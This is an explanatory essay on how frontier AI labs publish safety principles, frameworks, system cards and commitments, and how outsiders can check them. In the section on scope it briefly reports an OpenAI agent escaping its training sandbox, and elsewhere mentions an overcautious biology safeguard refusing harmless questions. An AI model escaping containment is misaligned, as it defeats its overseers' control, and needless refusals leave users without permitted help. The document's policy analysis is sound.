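# How an AI lab publishes safety principles and can be held to them

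## What a lab's published safety principles are

A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). After training and testing a model, a lab makes a release decision, which means deciding whether to let people outside the company use it, or whether to let its own staff use it widely. A model that helps a student through a virology course could also help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, so a lab that sells access to such a model has to decide how to handle that misuse.

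A lab's safety principles are its published statement of how it sees safety risks and what it will and will not do about them. Labs usually spread these principles over several documents with different names and readers, and a promise in one may depend on a definition in another. People who want to hold a lab to its word look for commitments, which are statements of what the lab will do that are specific enough for an outsider to tell if the lab broke them. The number of commitments varies widely between documents, and some contain almost none.

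### Why labs write them

One reason a lab publishes safety principles is to decide in advance what staff should do, since a procedure is easier to write when no launch date depends on it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. In the same post, the company said it had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to help it spot progress in capability and plan its response.

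Staff can also push a lab to put its principles in writing. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles in June 2018 after more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military project that applied AI to drone footage. The principles listed things Google said it would not build, including weapons. Such a list also helps with recruiting, because engineers with a choice of employers will want to see it before signing a contract. Google then used the principles to train staff. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias, one of the subjects the principles cover.

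Governments are another audience. Clark's (2018) written testimony to the US House of Representatives on OpenAI's behalf ended with the company's Charter, which OpenAI had just published. OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with its five current principles.

A lab's precautions do less good if its competitors take none, because someone refused by one lab's model can try another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem that the companies acknowledge. A lab that publishes a promise invites its competitors to match it, but if they don't, the lab has a reason to loosen its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do.

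A less flattering reading is that principles are publicity. The Decoder immediately read OpenAI's latest set this way in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, which treats the post as a probable reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives this reading some support by explaining the company's habit of buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue as an expression of its belief in universal prosperity. Still, a promise made for publicity can be as definite and as easy to check as a sincere one.

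### Five kinds of document

A lab's leaders use a statement of principles to set out what the company is for and what it will refuse to do. OpenAI did this in its 2018 Charter, and Google did it in its seven AI principles the same year. The language is mostly broad, but OpenAI made a specific promise in the Charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no such promise in OpenAI's 2026 principles.

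A frontier safety framework is a procedure for testing a lab's most capable models for severe risks and deciding what protection they need. The lab sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and promises to test whether a model has reached them. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filtering users' requests or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical form as an if-then rule: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer adds security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

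Labs use different names for the same kind of framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Some labs revise theirs much more often than others. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version and found nine from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind, while five companies had published only one.

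A behaviour document, often called a model spec, describes how a lab's model should answer, when it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. A framework, by contrast, covers the conduct of the company. The behaviour document is the easiest of the five to test from outside, because anyone with an account can send the model a request and compare the answer with the text. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with leading the industry in openness here because it publishes both its specs and its system prompts, the standing instructions a lab gives a model before a user types anything.

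A lab publishes a system card with each model, reporting the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. Labs often revise a card after publishing it, though readers tend to treat it as final. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June and lists corrections made two days later, most of them small. OpenAI (2026) amended the card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September and again on 29 September, the second time to cover a new product built on the model.

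A risk report covers all of a lab's models together, rather than a single model, and gives the lab's reasons for continuing. Anthropic has promised to publish one every three to six months. The two kinds of report depend on each other. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic "alignment risk" (roughly, the risk from a model acting against its makers' intentions) from very low to low, and referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasoning.

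The remaining kind is the joint pledge, a set of promises that several labs make together, usually at a government's invitation. The most important pledge for frameworks was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish a framework, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

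| Document | Who writes it | How often it changes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | The lab's leadership | Rarely; OpenAI's two are eight years apart | Whether the wording has changed; seldom the lab's conduct |
| Frontier safety framework | The lab | Anywhere from never to several times a year | Whether thresholds, promised tests and consequences match later system cards |
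| Behaviour document | The lab | On no fixed schedule | Whether the model acts as described |
| System card or risk report | The lab, sometimes with outside testers | A card with each model, plus amendments; risk reports every few months at Anthropic | Which tests the lab reports and what it concluded from them |
| Joint pledge | Several labs, usually with a government | Seldom after signing; new summits bring new pledges | Whether each signer did the thing promised |

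### One subject, from principle to test result

Help with making biological weapons runs through nearly all of these documents, which makes it a good subject for seeing how they connect.

At the highest level, a lab publishes general statements of principle. In April 2026, for example, Altman wrote that very powerful models might make it easier to create new pathogens, and he proposed a society-wide defence with countermeasures that work against any pathogen. No one could show that OpenAI had broken this statement, because it is a forecast and an appeal, and it leaves open what OpenAI would do if it found that it had built such a model.

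Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a search engine would have found that year doesn't count. Helping an expert with a known agent doesn't count either. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. Other labs set different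 thresholds, but nearly all of them consider, in some form, who gets help, with what, and compared to what.

A lab needs to test its models for dangerous capabilities. One Anthropic system card lists ten biological evaluations, including long virology tasks, a test of whether the model can evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders, and an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. The list also includes red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did some of this work with CAISI, a US government testing centre.

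OpenAI's results show successive models getting closer to its High threshold for biological risk. METR recounts that OpenAI found o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan known biological threats, which rated "medium" on the scale it used then. Versions of its later deep research tool, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for an agent that browses the web and carries out tasks, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level.

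So the card doesn't quite report what the framework requires. The threshold concerns what a model can do, but OpenAI acted because it could not be sure what the model could do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, added protections in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out help with biological weapons. Acting on such doubts is more cautious than the threshold requires, but it leaves much to the lab's judgement, because an outsider can't easily tell when a doubt is large enough to count.

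In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model gives only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but noted some uncertainty. To test such a conclusion, a reader needs to know how the lab ran the evaluation and what score it would have considered concerning. The STREAM checklist sets out what outsiders need to know about chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) measures three labs' reports against it.

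The chain of documents continues after the June card. Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that passed biology questions to a less capable model, and it caught many harmless ones, such as requests to explain a lab result. Two months after the card, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version that cut these hand-offs by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Someone who had read only the principles, the framework and the card would have had an out-of-date picture of how Anthropic restricted access to the model's knowledge of biology.

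### From two statements to twelve frameworks

The version dates below come from Zhu. The dates for the European code, the California law and METR's assessment are in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the New Delhi pledge.

- April 2018: OpenAI presents its new Charter to Congress.
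- June 2018: Google publishes seven AI principles and a list of applications it will not pursue.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its framework; sixteen companies sign the Seoul pledge.
- June and July 2024: Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a coding start-up, follow.
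- February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA publish frameworks, xAI's as a draft.
- April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of its framework.
- July 2025: The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears.
- September 2025: California passes its frontier AI transparency law, in force from January 2026.
- February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy; a summit in India yields the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.
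- April 2026: OpenAI publishes five new principles; Meta and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks.
- July 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.4, still the latest in METR's *Published company policies* in November.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and later releases it at that level.
- November 2026: METR publishes an independent assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

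In September 2026, Zhu counted twelve companies with a frontier safety framework, the newest count available as of December. METR had counted the same number nine months earlier. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the month of the Seoul pledge, seven of them in the fortnight around the next summit, in Paris, and the list did not grow after that fortnight. This timing suggests that the pledge got companies to write frameworks.

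METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers still without a framework, including Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at either company, or at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Having a framework is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%.

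## What to put in the document

Anyone drafting safety principles must decide seven things: what the lab believes about the risks, which models and harms the text covers, which values take priority when they conflict, what the lab will not do, what research it will publish or withhold, who inside the company is responsible, and how the text may change. Labs rarely settle all seven in one document. Other documents fill some of the gaps, but others leave readers guessing what the lab intends.

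The best-known texts to compare are from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The oldest are Google's 2018 principles and the Charter of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organisation. Google replaced its list in February 2025, and the current version is *Our AI Principles*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a long essay published six months before the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam Altman arranged OpenAI's April 2026 principles under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

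| Part | Google, 2018 | Google, current | OpenAI, 2018 Charter | Anthropic, 2023 | Altman, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the risks | Almost none | Almost none | A late race to AGI could leave no time for precautions | A full argument and three scenarios | A few companies could hold all the power; models could help make pathogens |
| Scope | All Google's AI applications | All its AI models and applications | Mainly AGI | Mainly future, very powerful systems | Everything OpenAI builds, and society's response |
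| Order of values | Benefits must substantially exceed risks | Nearly the same test | Duty to humanity comes first | A "balancing act" | Caution when uncertain; empowerment may give way to resilience |
| Will not do | Four kinds of application | No list | Enable uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Train dangerous traits into models able to do serious harm | No list |
| Research | Share knowledge "responsibly" | Share what it learns about safety | Publish less over time, but more on safety | Generally keep capabilities work private | Nothing |
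| Who is responsible | Nobody named | A process, but nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| How the text may change | Willing to adapt | Nothing | Nothing | Plans will change quickly | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why |

### Beliefs about the risks

When a lab states its beliefs, readers can see the reasons for the rest of the document and notice later if the lab's conduct stops matching those beliefs. Anthropic devoted much of its essay to its beliefs. It started with the computing power used for the largest models, which had been growing about tenfold a year, and argued that more computing power makes models more capable in fairly predictable ways. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%, and admitted that this estimate relied partly on intuition. It added that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably,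 and that companies or countries racing each other might deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make such systems safe. It described three scenarios instead, with a plan for each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely enough. The main dangers are then misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic would speed up beneficial uses and perhaps move some staff to helping policymakers.
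- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to others.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop anyone building one. If the situation were slightly less bad, it might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime.

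Anthropic's three scenarios are useful because each belief comes with something the lab would do about it. The weak point is how anyone would know which scenario they were in. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three and named no particular test result that would move it from one to another. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI arrives. It also wrote that it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't, but it didn't specify how much would be enough. Anthropic comes closer to an answer in its later risk reports.

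In his notes on the essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak objects that Anthropic didn't discuss anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster. He also objects that it never explained how its actions would affect other labs. The first objection is right, since the essay covers the technology in detail but barely mentions money. The second is only partly fair, because Anthropic did consider one such effect when it kept most of its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI progress.

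In 2018, OpenAI's stated worry was a race in the last stage before AGI. In 2026, Altman presented the main choice as whether a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or many people have access to it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a move from long-term safety towards social and economic questions. Altman also discusses GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each one. Because he states these beliefs, readers can dispute them specifically, for example by arguing that the GPT-2 worry was reasonable at the time or that the lesson won't carry over to much stronger models.

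Google's two texts give a reader much less to disagree with. In 2018 Google wrote that powerful technology raises powerful questions, and in the current version it mentions "evolving complexities and risks". To learn what Google thinks could go badly wrong, a reader has to look in its Frontier Safety Framework instead.

Published beliefs also let outsiders correct a lab before it acts on a mistake. OpenAI set out some of its assumptions in a separate document, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replied that the company was wrong to assume AI could remain a "mere tool" that people direct. He expected sudden jumps in what AI can do, and thought some current trends in its behaviour would reverse as it became more capable. He still praised OpenAI's core principles and asked the other major labs to publish similar documents.

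### Which models and which harms

The scope of the principles determines when a reader can complain that the lab has broken them. In 2018 Google chose the widest scope, applying its objectives to any AI application, whether the problem is a biased result, a loss of privacy or a weapon. For borderline uses, it sensibly planned to consider how close the technology was to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large the effect would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something for one customer. A cloud computing company needs that last distinction because it can answer for what it builds to order but not for everything its customers build.

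OpenAI's Charter is mostly about AGI, which it defines by economic performance. It offers little guidance for the long period in which a lab sells powerful products that fall short of that definition. By 2026, as Desmarais noted, AGI had become one part of a wider rollout of AI. Altman covers catastrophic harm, "local harms" and corrosive effects on society in a single sentence, but doesn't indicate which of these OpenAI would put the most effort into.

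None of the texts has a rule for models that a lab trains and uses only inside the company, though Google and Altman both write about building AI as well as deploying it. A drafter should state which rules, if any, apply to these models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. A safety document that applies only from the release decision onward would have given no guidance to the people handling that incident.

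### Values that conflict

Values that each look fine on a list can conflict. For example, a medical tool might become more accurate if the company collects more patient data. In 2018, Google listed being socially beneficial as its first objective and protecting privacy as its fifth, but it did not indicate that the order was a ranking, so a manager could defend either collecting the extra data or not collecting it.

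Instead of a ranking, Google had a general test that weighed benefits against risks. In 2018 it promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed "only where" it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The current version has a similar line about models whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks, but it omits the word "only" and appears under the heading "Bold innovation". Someone could read it as a limit or as a description of what Google likes to build. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, a page from a service that archives companies' policies, puts the "only" back in its paraphrase, which is a generous reading that Google's wording doesn't require.

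OpenAI made the boldest ranking in its Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before your own, so this puts humanity ahead of investors. OpenAI added that it would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The ranking helps less when humanity's own interests conflict. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how things turned out, and staying there means going fast. Its only rule for when speed and care conflict was a promise to stop competing with a safer project that got close to AGI first.

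Anthropic was open about facing the same conflict. It argued that safety researchers need large models because the most serious problems may appear only in them and some safety methods don't work on small ones. But building large models could also make dangerous technology arrive sooner. Anthropic called its handling of this a balancing act, which is an honest description but too vague for anyone to predict a decision from it.

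Altman gives two rules. The first is that OpenAI will be cautious when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. The second is that at some point it may have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, which in practice would mean restricting what users can do so that society has time to prepare. Both rules would help if a new model turned out to be very good at hacking. The first supports a restricted launch, and customers would know from the second that the restrictions may last. Altman doesn't say who would decide when to trade empowerment for resilience. Under his first heading, democratization, he promises that democratic processes and not just AI labs will shape the key decisions about AI, but he names no process. The Decoder asked how this could work while AI labs spend millions on lobbying, and pointed out that Altman's idea of spreading power is to give everyone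 access to AI, which OpenAI could do while remaining a central provider.

For each likely conflict between two values, the drafter should write one sentence that names both, states which normally takes priority, and identifies who may decide otherwise.

### What the lab will not do

Refusals are usually the easiest part for an outsider to apply, because it's enough to see the forbidden thing happen. They also protect employees, who can point to the text when a manager asks for something it rules out. Google named four areas in 2018, and they vary a lot in firmness:

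- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google immediately allowed exceptions where the benefits were much greater, so this works as a balancing test with a stern title.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. This is the firmest of the four, although a company could still argue about the principal purpose of a drone's camera software.
- Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Governments disagree about what those are.
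- Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which raises the same difficulty.

Google then listed work it would continue to do for governments and the military, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. More labs should do this, because readers can tell much more accurately where a prohibition ends when they also know what is allowed. The current principles have no such list, since Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in the 2025 revision.

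The only firm refusal in Anthropic's essay is to deliberately train traits such as deception into models capable of serious harm. Anthropic planned to study how these traits might arise by training them into small models too weak to be dangerous. The promise is a good one because it deals with a risk that the safety work itself creates, and few people would think to ask for it. In its Charter, OpenAI undertook to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", but how much this rules out depends almost entirely on how readers interpret "unduly".

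Altman lists no refusals in the 2026 principles. He comes closest when he predicts that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He doesn't say which problems would be serious enough, whether OpenAI would stop training models or just stop releasing them, who would judge that the problem had been solved, or what OpenAI would do if its competitors carried on. OpenAI did pause some of its work in September after an agent escaped, and Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". But someone who read the principles in April couldn't have predicted that an escaped agent would be enough to cause a pause, and OpenAI wouldn't have broken them by continuing.

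Two months after the pause, OpenAI tried to be more definite in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that a lab show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true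 of the text as it stands, but a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman did write that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a lab could turn that into a test.

### Research to publish or withhold

A paper on a cheaper way to train models can help a careless competitor as much as a leaked model would, so a lab needs a publication policy for safety reasons. The document should include that policy because a lab also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and without a stated policy, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding research for safety or for commercial advantage.

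In 2018, when OpenAI was publishing most of its research, it predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Research organisations rarely announce so early that they will become less open. But OpenAI did not say which concerns would justify withholding a paper, so almost any amount of secrecy later would fit the prediction.

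Anthropic sorted its research into three types:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.
- Research on what it calls alignment capabilities develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
- Alignment science checks whether those methods have worked, and looks for ways in which they fail.

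This policy is much better than a general promise to share responsibly, because a reader can ask which type a paper belongs to. Some papers are hard to classify. Anthropic acknowledged that people dispute whether training on human ratings was safety research, because it also made models easier to sell, but the company believes it was. Anthropic also gave an example of holding back a product. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed.

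Google promised in 2018 to publish educational materials, best practices and research that would help more people develop useful AI, and mentioned no reason to hold anything back. Altman's post on OpenAI's 2026 principles doesn't discuss publishing research. It also doesn't mention the OpenAI Charter, which the company left on its website, so a reader can't be sure whether the new principles replaced the Charter or whether the Charter's 2018 promise to share safety research still applies. A lab that issues a new statement should add a line that withdraws the old one or keeps it in force.

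### Who is responsible, and how the text may change

None of these texts identifies a person, post or committee that has to apply it. When Google published its principles in 2018, CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for following them. Google's current principles now describe a governance process that runs from model development to monitoring after launch, and its public policy site points to a four-phase process for responsible development and a yearly progress report. These descriptions cover the stages of the process in some detail but don't identify who can stop a launch.

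The document should at least give the job title of the person who decides whether a principle applies, and say where an employee can go to disagree. If nobody is responsible for a principle, each team can assume that another team is handling it, and an outsider who thinks the company has broken it has no specific person to contact.

Altman handles changes to the text best. He reserves the right to revise OpenAI's positions as the company learns more, and promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. That promise may be the easiest in the document to check. Anthropic's essay said openly that the company had little attachment to its research plans and would change them quickly, but promises to the public need different rules, and the essay had none for changing those. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its Charter would guide it throughout the development of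 AGI, and didn't provide a way to change it. A lab that leaves out rules for changes will probably change the text anyway, and readers will have to find the changes themselves.

### When the lab is small

Smaller labs face the same seven decisions, but some matter more or less for them. Magic, a coding start-up, adopted the big labs' format and wrote a frontier safety framework, which METR lists under the name AGI Readiness Policy. By contrast, Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s whole public statement was a little over 200 words as of August 2025, including an invitation to apply for a job. The company plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, and intends to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead".

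Knowing whether safety is ahead of capability requires measuring both on the same scale, and Safe Superintelligence offers no way to do that. The omission matters more than it would at a lab with customers. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models often, and anyone can test them and read their system cards. A lab that plans no release until its work is finished gives outsiders nothing to test, and its most dangerous period comes before the release decision. Its principles would need to cover training, internal use and security, and name someone who can halt the work. Safe Superintelligence's statement covers none of this, though it claims that the company's business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure.

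Thinking Machines Lab puts openness first and plans to publish technical posts, papers and code frequently. It also promises to prevent misuse of the models it releases while giving users as much freedom as possible. It promises to share what it learns about building safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by sharing code, datasets and model specs. Outsiders can check whether the lab is sharing its work by looking at what it has posted. The lab's principles don't list anything it would withhold.

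If a lab publishes research but releases no frontier model, its main safety decision is what to publish. The lab can't recall a paper, dataset or model weights once people have copied them. So the part of the document on research, which big labs can keep short, needs the most detail: who reviews a paper before release, what would make them hold it back, and whether they could release part of it or share it with a few trusted researchers first.

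A frontier lab has to ask what its model makes possible for the first time, while a smaller lab usually asks about marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other labs' models already pose. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* assesses marginal risk for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models that anyone can download and modify. The lab ran its own tests, and four outside organisations looked for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Since users can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, the lab also trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and tested those. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what available models already gave, so the lab concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

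That reasoning is sound for one release, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. The lab calls its post "not a complete release standard". It has yet to decide what evidence would justify each step towards wider access and what would make it pause, and it plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later. Listing these open questions is better than leaving them out, because readers then know what to ask for next.

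METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. The developer starts with cheap preliminary tests. The template sets a threshold for general capability and early thresholds for hazards, and includes a second set of measures for frontier models. A small lab can therefore write the stricter rules now, before it has to follow them, and state what would bring them into force.

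### Short principles or long ones

The case for keeping principles short and general is that they last and help people with situations nobody foresaw. As of October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to Google's principles since it began archiving them, while Google DeepMind revised its much more detailed framework in April. Engineers can remember three or five principles when they have to make a decision, but they won't remember a long procedure. General principles can also be a starting point for more specific documents. OpenAI described the positions in its June 2026 policy agenda as a translation of its mission and principles. One position, that a US government centre should have to test the most capable models, goes well beyond anything in the principles.

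The case against general principles is that nobody can be held to them. "Universal prosperity" could justify building more data centres or giving away the profits, and "resilience" could justify releasing a model early to help defenders or holding it back to hinder attackers. General principles do last, but that is a weaker argument for them than it looks. Google removed its pledge on weapons but kept a version of its general test of benefits and risks. OpenAI left its promise to stop competing out of its new principles but kept its mission. These cases suggest that general principles last partly because they rarely prevent a company from doing what it wants.

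A longer document does not necessarily commit a lab to more. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). That length leaves room for more commitments, but it can also make their absence harder to notice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that even in these frameworks, thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

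It is probably best to publish a short statement in which each principle refers to the document that puts it into practice. Google's current principles refer readers to its Frontier Safety Framework. In its separate safety document, OpenAI names the Preparedness Framework as its guide for hard tradeoffs. Altman mentions neither document in OpenAI's 2026 principles, so someone who reads only those principles wouldn't know that OpenAI has a procedure for dangerous models.

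Where a commitment appears in a paragraph also matters. When OpenAI repeated its five principles in the policy agenda, it kept only the first sentence under each heading. Under adaptability, it kept the sentence about being prepared to update its positions and left out the next one, which promised to be transparent about changes.

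## How firmly to promise and how to word it

A lab can present its plan to address a risk as an aspiration, a public goal, a promise that depends on competitors, a conditional commitment or an unconditional commitment, roughly in order of increasing firmness. How firmly a lab commits is separate from how precisely it words the commitment. It may set an exact measure and a date for a goal it doesn't promise to reach, but word an outright promise so vaguely that nobody can measure whether it was kept.

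### From aspiration to unconditional commitment

An aspiration describes where the lab would like to end up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses, and OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Since nobody yet knows how to write a rigorous safety case for a model with unfamiliar abilities, a promise to have one would be either false or empty. Staff can at least use the aspiration to decide what to work on. But OpenAI can't fail to meet it, because it set no deadline.

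A public goal is a target that a lab announces and reports on without promising to reach it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, a measure (a report comparing the two sets of findings) and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. A lab can aim higher when missing the target isn't a breach, and readers can judge from its stated confidence how hard it thinks the work is. But the lab chooses its own goals and decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

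A promise that depends on competitors applies only if other labs are in a certain position or behave in a certain way. For example, Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build such a model. This burdens the lab less than an unconditional promise to delay, because it never has to wait while a careless competitor overtakes it. However, outsiders need information about several companies to tell whether one of them broke its promise.

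A conditional commitment is an if-then promise, the usual form in frontier safety frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for hacking until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives, and the promise restricts the lab little until then. But the lab usually decides for itself whether the condition has been met and when the promised response can end. Read literally, OpenAI's clause lets the company end the halt by writing down a standard, although the framework's general rule that Critical models need safeguards during development would still apply.

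In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had announced the rewrite only once it suspected that the model had reached that level, but nobody could call this a broken promise, because OpenAI had written "expect" and not "will".

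No one can argue about whether an unconditional commitment has been triggered. For example, Anthropic promised to publish its risk reports every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has. It also promises to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and not to impose contract terms that discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But labs are reluctant to make very demanding promises unconditionally. Anthropic once promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

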